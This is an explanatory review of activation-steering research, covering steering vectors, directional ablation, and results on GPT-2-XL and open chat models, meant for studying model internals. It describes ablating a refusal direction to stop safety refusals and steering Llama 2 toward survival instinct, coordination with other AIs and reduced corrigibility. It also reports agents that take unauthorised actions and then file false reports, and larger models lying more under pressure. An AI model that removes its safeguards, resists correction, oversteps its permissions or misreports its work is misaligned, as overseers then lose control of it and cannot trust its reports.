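# Activation steering from small language models to frontier models

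## What activation steering is and how its effects are measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal values the model computes as it generates text. The trained parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when researchers stop adding the vector. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training, while prompting changes only the text the model receives. Activation steering became widely known in 2023 through experiments on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers then applied it to open chat models up to almost fifty times larger, and later to frontier models (the most capable of their day) such as Anthropic's Claude. It is hard to establish whether steering became stronger, caused more side effects or merely worked differently in larger models, partly because the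 number that sets steering strength isn't comparable between models.

### The residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL uses 1,600 numbers per token. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 and has 32 layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token.

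Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back in. It does this twice, first with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Since all layers read and add to the same total, anything a researcher adds at layer 13 reaches layer 14 and every layer above it.

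### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

To find a vector for a property, researchers start with a contrast pair, two texts that differ mainly in that property. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair, such as the words "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. This technique, which they named activation addition (ActAdd), needs almost no data, but the resulting vector also includes the effects of any other differences between the two texts.

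Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs so that incidental differences tend to cancel. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang; (A) is yes and (B) is no. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from people, the positive text ends in A and the negative text ends in B, and everything before the letter is identical. They record the activations at the letter and take the mean difference:

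v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, and h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the residual-stream vectors for the positive and negative text of pair i. During generation they add the result at the same layer:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the property. Studies add the vector at different token positions. ActAdd changes only some positions, in practice those at the beginning of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Experiments with the same α can therefore differ in how long the steering is applied.

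Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Raj (2026) ran a similar search in *How Far Can You Steer?* on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of them, each with 32 layers, responded best between layers 11 and 16, but Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, responded best at layers 17 to 19.

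There are more elaborate ways to derive v, but when *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several methods on open-ended questions, the plain mean difference did best on most datasets. More recently, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, and found that trained steering vectors tend to do less damage for a given effect than vectors computed directly. Still, most of the evidence on scale comes from mean differences, SAE features or closely related methods.

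Adding the steering vector also changes what the later layers contribute, because they read the shifted residual stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the residual stream after the last layer as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of those contributions. Doubling α doubles αv, but there is no reason to expect it to double the change in the text.

### Removing a direction

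Researchers can also take a direction out of the activations. This operation, directional ablation, uses only the direction of v and ignores its length. Write v̂ for v divided by its own length, so that v̂ has length 1. The dot product h·v̂ then gives the amount of h that lies along that direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They added this vector at a single layer to make models refuse, and ablated it to stop them refusing. They ablated it at every layer and token position, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Ablation has no coefficient to tune, and it changes each token's vector in proportion to how strongly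 the direction is present, whereas addition shifts every vector by the same amount.

For example, let h = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and let v = (2, 0, 0). With α = 2, addition adds (4, 0, 0) to h and gives (7, 0, 4). For ablation, v̂ is (1, 0, 0) and h·v̂ is 3, so ablation subtracts (3, 0, 0) from h and leaves (0, 0, 4). Making v ten times as long would change the result of addition but not of ablation, which uses only v's direction.

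Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of contrast pairs. An SAE is an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called features, match a concept that a person can name. Researchers steer with a feature in the usual way, multiplying its direction by a coefficient and adding the result to the residual stream, as McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) do in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*.

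### Why raw coefficients do not compare

Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream. In the example above, the added vector has length 4 and the residual stream has length 5, so the relative strength is 4/5 = 0.8. If the same vector is added to a model whose residual stream has length 50, the relative strength falls to 0.08. The same coefficient of 2 therefore makes a drastic edit in the first model but a slight one in the second.

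*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, under the same protocol, steering required coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. The paper attributes this gap mainly to the two models' autoencoders, which follow different conventions for the length of a feature's direction. But its steering formula already divides by that length, so differences in the size of the models' residual streams probably account for part of the gap.

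The relative length of raw steering vectors varies even within one model family. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured mean-difference vectors in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The raw vectors were between 0.12 and 0.27 of the length of the residual stream, with no clear dependence on model size. When they used raw coefficients, one fixed layer and a simple score, steering seemed to become steadily more effective as model size increased. Once they equalised relative strength and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, they found no significant trend. Their interval still allows a moderate rise, so size may still matter, but the results show that a study's units and settings can create an apparent scaling trend.

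Researchers express relative strength in slightly different ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the formula h' = h + α|h|v̂, where |h| is the length of the current token's own vector, so α is itself the relative strength. Raj instead divides by the average length at the layer. McKenzie and colleagues calibrate by outcome. For each SAE feature, they look for the coefficient at which a judge model gives the first attempt at an answer an average score of 30 out of 100. This makes the disturbance roughly equal across features but gives little information about how large a vector each one needed.

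A relative strength of 1 is extreme in some models. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that handles both images and text, reports residual-stream lengths of about 244 to 391 and mean-difference vectors of length 33 to 59. Adding such a vector with α = 1 gives a relative strength of about one seventh. Adding a full residual-stream length would go about seven times beyond any contrast in the data and would probably produce degenerate text. Wu and colleagues found that the steering effect rises with strength, peaks at low to intermediate values and then declines as the model's output breaks down. A weak result at one strength may therefore come from steering too little or too much.

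### What researchers measure

Effect size is the change in the target behaviour relative to the same model without steering. How large it looks depends on the scoring. Many studies use questions with two possible answers and read the model's scores for each without letting it write anything. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, take the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour, subtract the logit of the other answer, and report how far steering moves this difference. Raj turns the two logits into a probability:

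p = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the matching and opposing answers. The two scales can disagree. A shift of 1 in the logit difference raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the model was undecided, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if the difference already stood at 3. Two models with different starting habits can thus show equal effects on one scale and very unequal effects on the other.

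Scoring of this kind is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the text that users read. For free text, researchers usually have a second language model grade each response. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 grade on a scale of 1 to 10, and Raj used a scale of 0 to 4 with a judge that was not shown which condition it was grading. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and added a classifier for harmful content because a response can avoid those phrases and still be nonsense. Model judges also make mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues tried one that rated how far a response recovered from steering on a scale of 0 to 10. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to the responses it had scored 8 or higher, and the researchers left the judge out of their main results.

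Steering sometimes works in one format but not the other. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) found that CAA made a model more corrigible on multiple-choice questions but not in free text. Raj took his settings from multiple-choice tests in which the vectors worked, but in free text, hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he steered towards hallucination or away from it. Free-text scores are noisier, but they are better evidence of how a steered model will behave in use.

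An average can also hide failures, so a second measure is the share of inputs that steering moves in the intended direction. Braun and colleagues instead count the inputs on which steering lowers the preference for the intended answer, which they call anti-steerable. On Llama 2 7B Chat, about a third of all samples were anti-steerable, even though the average effect was positive. They use "steerability" to cover both the size of the shift and how reliably it occurs.

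Any change other than the intended one is a side effect. Capability loss is a drop in performance on tasks that steering was not meant to affect. Panickssery and colleagues measured it with ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Raj set a capability budget, a limit on how much accuracy he would give up on three tests. Coherence is whether the output is still fluent and relevant. Turner and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Yang and colleagues have a judge score each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. They take the harmonic mean of these two scores and a 0-to-2 score for expressing the concept. The mean is zero if any of the three is zero, so a response that only repeats the target word scores zero however clearly it expresses the concept.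 They also track bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

The range of steerable concepts is the least standardised measure because each study chooses its own concepts. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, and Yang and colleagues tested 500 concepts taken from SAE features. Wu and colleagues tested 24 concepts and defined success explicitly. For example, the Paris vector had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. Steering had a stronger effect on objects, people and cities than on abstractions, so the choice of concepts affects how steerable a model appears.

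A large enough disturbance will change almost any model's output, so researchers compare a steering vector with control vectors, which are random or unrelated vectors of the same length. If a control produces the same change, the change does not depend on the steering vector's direction. Raj used three kinds of control. The first was purely random. The second was made by randomly swapping the positive and negative labels before averaging, which kept the data and procedure but made the labels meaningless. The third was a random vector scaled until it disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control had effects near zero.

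### Three size classes

The evidence comes from three classes of model. GPT-2-scale models have around 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and are base models, trained only to predict text. Open chat models have about 7 to 70 billion parameters and are trained further to converse and follow instructions. Anyone can download them and edit their activations. Frontier models are mostly closed, so outsiders cannot access their activations. Most measurements therefore come from the companies that built them, which seldom publish parameter counts.

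Size is therefore confounded with other differences. Llama 2 Chat has more parameters than GPT-2-XL, but it has also had chat training, and most studies of it average over hundreds of contrast pairs instead of using a single pair. Small chat models help separate these factors. Gemma-2-2B-it, one of the two models that Yang and colleagues tested, is close to GPT-2-XL in size but has had chat training. Comparing models within one family, with the same method at every size, comes closer to isolating the effect of scale, though Wu and colleagues point out that even the Qwen3 models were trained separately.

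## Early demonstrations on GPT-2-scale models

Researchers were already controlling language models' text through their activations before the 2023 experiments on GPT-2-XL. The earlier methods found the right change by optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a set of numbers to improve a score. Activation addition instead computes the change by subtracting one set of activations from another. The early evidence for it comes mostly from demonstrations, in which researchers choose a vector and a prompt and look at what the model writes. There are also some larger measurements, mainly on one topic, weddings.

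### Forerunners that relied on optimisation

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, paired an ordinary language model with a small attribute model, which scores how well a text fits a topic or sentiment. The attribute model could be a list of words on the topic, or a single trained layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. During generation, they ran the language model forward, scored the result and worked backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the score fastest. They shifted the activations in that direction and let the model continue. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) puts the number of gradient steps at about ten.

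Bayes' rule explains why two separate models are enough. If y is a text and a is the desired attribute, then

p(y|a) ∝ p(y) · p(a|y)

The language model supplies p(y), the probability of the text, and the attribute model supplies p(a|y), the probability that the text has the attribute. To steer towards a different attribute, researchers replace only the attribute model. But they have to compute new gradients for every text, so the method doesn't produce a reusable vector.

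Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did produce vectors, one for each sentence. They froze a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and searched for the vector z that made a chosen sentence x as probable as possible:

z = argmax Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

The sum runs over the tokens of the sentence. For each target sentence, they adjusted z by gradient descent and tried adding it at several places in the network, from the input to the step just before the logits. The best vectors made the model reproduce the target sentences almost perfectly. This showed that a frozen model would respond to an added vector, but each new vector required a new search. An optimised vector may also work by exploiting some quirk of the network, so its success is weaker evidence of how the model normally represents a concept.

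Some of the researchers who developed activation addition had already tried subtracting a vector from the activations of a far smaller network, which had 3.7 million parameters and had learned to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. To get the vector, they recorded the network's activations for the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference. When they subtracted it during a run, the mouse behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding it had little effect.

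### Activation addition step by step

Turner and colleagues applied the same subtraction to language models. Their method uses only forward passes, the computation a model performs when it processes text, without gradients or labelled data. In their best-known example, they steer the model's continuation of the prompt "I hate you because" with "Love" minus "Hate".

GPT-2-XL's tokenizer encodes "Love" as one token and "Hate" as two, so the researchers added a space to "Love" to make the lengths match. At each token position, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" just before layer 6 and multiplied the difference by 5. They then added the results to the activations of the prompt's first few tokens at the same layer. The first position was unchanged because both texts begin with the same marker, which makes the difference there zero. The model completed the prompt with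 an insult when unsteered and with a declaration of love when steered.

When the team added the "Love" activations without subtracting those of a second text, the generated text was not especially loving, even at a coefficient of 10. A model's activations probably contain a large component that is the same for almost any text, and the subtraction removes it.

One pair of prompts used to steer the model toward weddings was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Both contain the word "weddings", so if the activations represented only which words occur, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's would have removed the topic. The steered model still brought up weddings in reply to a prompt that didn't mention them.

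Much of the steering effect depends on what the model's intermediate layers compute from the chosen words, so adding a vector does more than insert an extra word into the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this with "Anger" minus "Calm", a vector they normally recorded and added just before layer 20. They instead took the difference between the two words' embeddings, the vectors that represent them before any layer has run, and added that at layer 20. The text became at most slightly angrier. Embeddings are shorter than later activations, which might explain the weak result, so the team also took a vector from layer 2 and enlarged it to the length of the usual one. This worked better than the embedding difference but still not as well as the usual vector.

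Dropping the optimisation made experiments fast. Turner and colleagues found most of their example pairs within minutes, on hardware that only had to run the model. They still had to find a suitable pair, layer and coefficient by trial and error.

### Measuring the wedding vector

To measure the effect, Turner and colleagues used a simpler vector, "weddings" minus a blank text, with a coefficient of 1. They gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and added the vector before each of its 48 layers in turn. For each layer, they sampled 200 completions of 40 tokens and counted those containing at least one of nine words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". About 2% of unsteered completions contained one of these words. Adding the vector at the first layer already raised that share. The effect peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions contained a wedding word, and declined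 in later layers.

This is a very large effect, but it comes from one prompt, which the team chose partly because it made weddings easy to mention. The score also counts words without measuring whether the text makes sense. Weddings seem to have been a favourable topic as well, since Turner and colleagues found gains of only 5 to 20% on other topics, with art an exception.

They next checked whether the vector changed the model's predictions only where it should. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words, and compared the average log-probability per token with and without steering. The ratio of the two perplexities is

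perplexity ratio = exp(L₀ − L₁)

where L₀ is the average for the normal model and L₁ the average for the steered one. A ratio below 1 means that the steered model predicts the text better. The ratio fell as documents contained more wedding words and stayed close to 1 on unrelated documents.

The choice of layer affected how much damage the vector did. The team ran a similar test on GPT-4-written sentences about the wedding and shipping industries. Adding the vector at layers earlier than 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably harder for the model to predict, while adding it at layers 10 to 17 improved predictions about weddings without this effect. Layer 6, which produced the most wedding talk, was therefore among the layers where steering harmed unrelated text, so the 90% figure and the finding of no side effects come from different settings.

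With the steering vector added at layer 16, the perplexity ratio was 0.875 on wedding sentences and 0.994 on shipping sentences. When the researchers instead put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, the ratios were 0.890 and 1.132. The vector had a slightly stronger effect on wedding sentences and avoided the 13% rise in perplexity on shipping sentences. People don't normally prompt a model by inserting a single word, so this comparison is better evidence that steering differs from inserting a word than that steering works better than prompting.

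A vector for a broader property was less precise. The researchers steered with "worst" minus a blank text and measured perplexity on restaurant reviews. Negative reviews became easier to predict than neutral or positive ones, as intended. But at most layers the vector made all three kinds easier to predict, which suggests it also carried something common to restaurant reviews.

Turner and colleagues tested general knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences in which the model must supply a missing word. The wedding vector barely changed how often the right word was among the model's top predictions. This is encouraging but covers only simple facts and one vector. The researchers also point out that GPT-2-XL is too weak for any test of how steering affects reasoning. It can hardly reason, so it has little reasoning ability to lose, and the small loss of capability at this scale can't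 show how much steering would impair a model that can work through a long problem.

### How hard the vectors pushed

These vectors were large by later standards. At layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was about as long as the residual stream, and the researchers multiplied it by 10, giving a relative strength close to 10. That is far above the relative strength of the raw Qwen3 vectors that Wu and colleagues measured. Part of the gap probably comes from using single pairs instead of averages.

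Despite these numbers, GPT-2-XL may not have needed stronger steering than later models. Tokens after the first few keep their own vectors and receive the change only indirectly, through attention. A relative strength of 10 on two tokens can therefore have a weaker effect than a much lower strength on every token the model writes. Adding a wedding vector at the end of the prompt instead made the effect somewhat stronger, but the completions often had broken grammar.

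In GPT-2-XL, a random vector as long as the "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector had no visible effect on the text at a coefficient of 1. At a coefficient of 10, it changed the content but left the text about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did but didn't make the text angry, so the anger came from the steering vector's direction.

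### Tests on larger models

In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say the method scales well with model size, but they base this on measurements of computing time. They compared how long a forward pass took with and without steering in models of 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. As the models grew, the percentage of time that steering added stayed about the same in one model family and fell in the other. This suggests that steering is practical to run in large models, but it doesn't show that steering works as well there.

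The same version reports replications on GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and LLaMA-13B. These tests were mostly informal. To the team, steering seemed to work about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, as on GPT-2-XL, or perhaps slightly better. GPT-J seemed harder to steer, for reasons they couldn't identify. A handful of prompts is too few to establish a trend with model size, but these impressions don't suggest a simple one in either direction.

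Turner and colleagues said they were unsure whether steering more capable models would let developers quickly adjust the models' goals or only ever produce superficial changes of style. The team's leader estimated a 65% chance that a competent group would, within eight months of research, find a vector that made a capable model reveal secrets it had been told to keep. The team also foresaw that only the companies running commercial models would be able to steer them.

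In the final version of the paper, Turner and colleagues added measurements on two larger models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They steered both away from toxic language and scored the results for toxicity and for disfluency, measured by perplexity.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
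| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Steering reduced toxicity by about 16% on OPT-6.7B and 5% on LLaMA-3-8B. LLaMA-3-8B has only about a fifth more parameters, but it also belongs to a later model family, was trained on far more text, and was less toxic and more fluent before steering. Any of these differences could matter more than size, so the smaller reduction can't be attributed to the extra parameters.

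Disfluency rose by 55% on OPT but only 6% on LLaMA-3, where toxicity also fell less, as would be expected if the vector simply had a weaker effect on LLaMA-3. Toxicity fell about three times as much on LLaMA-3 for each point of added disfluency, which would make it the easier model to steer, but this ratio is based on a toxicity change of just 0.006 and shouldn't carry much weight. The large loss of fluency on OPT is a clearer result, and it contrasts with the wedding experiments, which had suggested that steering had almost no side effects.

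### Failed vectors and selected examples

The printed examples make steering look more dependable than it was. For most demonstrations in their first account of the work, the researchers generated three completions and showed the best. For the opening "Love" example, they chose from thirty because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without swearing. They disclosed this selection, and it doesn't affect the word counts or perplexity tests, but readers cannot tell from the examples how often steering changes a completion in the intended way.

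Small changes to a pair of prompts could also make its vector much less effective. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at a coefficient of 10, but the same words in lower case had little effect at that coefficient, and the team ruled out a difference in vector length as the cause. They made the model write as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, but slight rewordings of that pair worked much less well. They spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model write French, without success. Steering at this scale could change sentiment, topic and some associations between facts, but the team could not use it to install a conditional rule, such as following the word "goose" with a set phrase.

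The coefficient at which steering broke the text was equally hard to predict. A wedding vector produced garbled sentences at 100, yet the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000. The text stayed readable at 2,000 partly because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. Beyond a certain size, a longer vector therefore reduces the prompt's share of the layer's input without making that input any larger. The researchers could not explain why the text broke down at 100.

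These demonstrations show that steering can affect GPT-2-XL's output, and the random-vector and perplexity tests make that conclusion fairly secure. The demonstrations don't establish how often a new vector will work on a new prompt. GPT-2-XL was also never trained to refuse requests or keep to a particular character, so steering it towards anger or conspiracy theories didn't have to overcome any such training. Testing that required chat models, such as those Panickssery and colleagues steered.

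## Honesty and refusal directions in open chat models

When researchers began to steer chat models in 2023, they concentrated on honesty and refusal, the two behaviours that mattered most for safety. They also replaced word counts from a single prompt with benchmarks of hundreds of questions, which made the effects easier to measure. However, the main honesty benchmark turned out to measure knowledge as much as honesty.

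### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answered most of them falsely. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones, with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. The activations apparently contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

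The attention part of each layer consists of separate units called heads, 32 of them in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. Each head produces a short vector, and the layer combines these vectors before adding the result to the residual stream. Li and colleagues joined every question to several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 examples, and recorded each head's vector at the last token. They then trained one classifier, or probe, for each head:

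p = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's vector, θ is a list of learned weights, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is true. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, was right on 83.3% of held-out examples.

The researchers steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote each token, they shifted each of these heads' vectors:

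x' = x + ασθ

In this formula, θ is a direction pointing from false towards true answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. On LLaMA-7B they settled on 48 heads, fewer than one in twenty of the model's heads, and a shift of 15 standard deviations. Of the directions they compared, the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers worked better than the probe's weights, and a random direction had almost no effect.

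The benchmark's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could score perfectly for truthfulness alone by answering "I have no comment" every time. Li and colleagues also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, which other teams had made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions and conversations. They used half of the questions to find the directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

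| Model | True, unsteered | True, steered | True × informative, unsteered | True × informative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 45.1% | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The main score rose by 12 points on the base model, 23 on Vicuna and 33 on Alpaca, although all three models have the same number of parameters. Differences in training alone can therefore nearly triple a method's effect.

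Side effects were also largest on Vicuna. Dividing one score by the other gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 93% to 84% on Vicuna but only from 99% to 98% on Alpaca. Li and colleagues' figures also imply that Vicuna's perplexity on ordinary web text roughly doubled, although they describe the damage to the models' predictions there as relatively low. When they increased the steering strength on LLaMA-7B, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, so the main score rose at first and then fell.

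With only 5% of the questions to work from, steering raised LLaMA-7B's main score to 43.5%, less than the 49.5% achieved by putting example questions and answers in the prompt. Using both gave 51.4%. In the same test, steering changed what the model wrote far more than how it ranked ready-made answers, as multiple-choice accuracy barely moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%.

Li and colleagues also tested the same directions, at the same strength, on other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. It rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, probably because its questions have a format similar to TruthfulQA's. The directions therefore helped with more than the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to find them, but the gains on the other benchmarks were much smaller.

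*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports higher truthfulness scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with little loss of general ability. But the experiment uses only 81 TruthfulQA questions, including those used to compute the steering vector, so the result depends on a few dozen answers.

### Beliefs, statements and benchmark answers

*Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguished a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which says what it believes even if the belief is wrong, and tried to steer honesty. The researchers showed chat models true statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and extracted a direction that separated the two cases. This direction correctly classified more than 90% of held-out examples.

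The researchers then built a lie detector from the direction by summing, over 20 middle layers, how far each token's activations pointed towards dishonesty. The detector responded to deliberate lies, but also to hallucinations and to passages in which a model only discussed what would happen if it lied. It therefore seems to respond to the topic of dishonesty as well as to lying itself.

Steering worked in both directions in their printed examples. Subtracting the vector made a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain say the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding it made a model prompted to lie give the true answer.

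On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, a fixed honesty vector raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion version. Computing a fresh vector for every question raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. Both methods raised accuracy more on the larger model, but this compares only two models, and the gains from fresh vectors differed by only 1.2 percentage points.

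The team also read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model but did not steer it. Choosing answers by a truthfulness direction gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 30% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The researchers concluded that larger models have a better internal concept of truth and that most of this gap comes from dishonesty. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can assign a high probability to a widespread misconception as a likely piece of text without asserting that it is true.

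Researchers have to measure a model's beliefs independently to separate honesty from knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this in two steps. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give it a reason to say something else, for example by asking for a press statement, and count the response as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that mixes knowledge with honesty would therefore make larger models look more honest than they are.

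Ren and colleagues found that methods from *Representation Engineering* partly improved honesty on this test, and later experiments found larger effects. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the steering over many layers, with strength following a bell curve. This beat both no steering and single-layer steering on six of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known or supplied facts and smaller in unfamiliar scenarios, such as those involving statistics. Honesty steering still works at 70 billion parameters, but these results don't show whether it works better than at 7 billion.

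A fixed vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so these gains must come from changing which of its stored information the model uses. The MASK results suggest that the vector mainly changes what the model will output. They aren't conclusive, because Ren and colleagues do not count an evasive reply as a lie. A vector that made a model more evasive would also raise their score, just as answering "I have no comment" raises truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

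More direct evidence comes from *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of AI agents that take unauthorised actions and then report falsely on what they did. In a replication with 196 new episodes, an honesty vector reduced the share of false reports from 0.77 to 0.52, and a random vector did not account for the drop. The directions that best detected lies didn't reduce lying, so finding where a model represents the truth is evidently not enough to make it tell the truth. Steering only the agent's reasoning worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report, while steering only the report produced repetitive text. The vector therefore probably affects a decision the agent makes before it starts the report.

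Steering with an honesty vector has also worked better than prompting for honesty in at least one use. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) steered Gemma-2-2b-it to produce an honest alternative to its own response, then showed both to a judge model asked to detect manipulation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.846 with the original response alone, 0.876 when the alternative came from an honesty prompt, and 0.911 when it came from steering. Adding an ordinary second response instead lowered the score to 0.778, so the benefit depended on the alternative being more honest.

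### Seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues tried one method, CAA, on a wider range of behaviours in models that already had safety training. They tested seven behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination, refusal, coordination with other AIs, survival instinct, myopic reward (taking a small reward now over a larger one later) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table gives results with the vector subtracted, absent and added. The multiple-choice figures are average probabilities of the answer that matches the behaviour, and the free-text figures are average scores from GPT-4. Some of these scores average below 1 because GPT-4 sometimes gave zero, although the scale nominally starts at 1.

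| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | 7B, free text (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
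| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Six of the seven vectors moved the multiple-choice answers as intended, both when added and when subtracted. Adding the seventh, for sycophancy, slightly lowered the score. In free text, the refusal vector had no effect, and the coordination score rose whether the team added or subtracted the vector. Larger coefficients might have produced bigger changes, but they degraded the text, so the researchers kept the coefficients low. Even when the average score moves as intended, some inputs can be anti-steerable, like those Braun and colleagues counted.

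These results show that CAA can steer several behaviours in models of two sizes, which are too few to establish a trend. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) has since added results on refusal for the 70-billion-parameter model.

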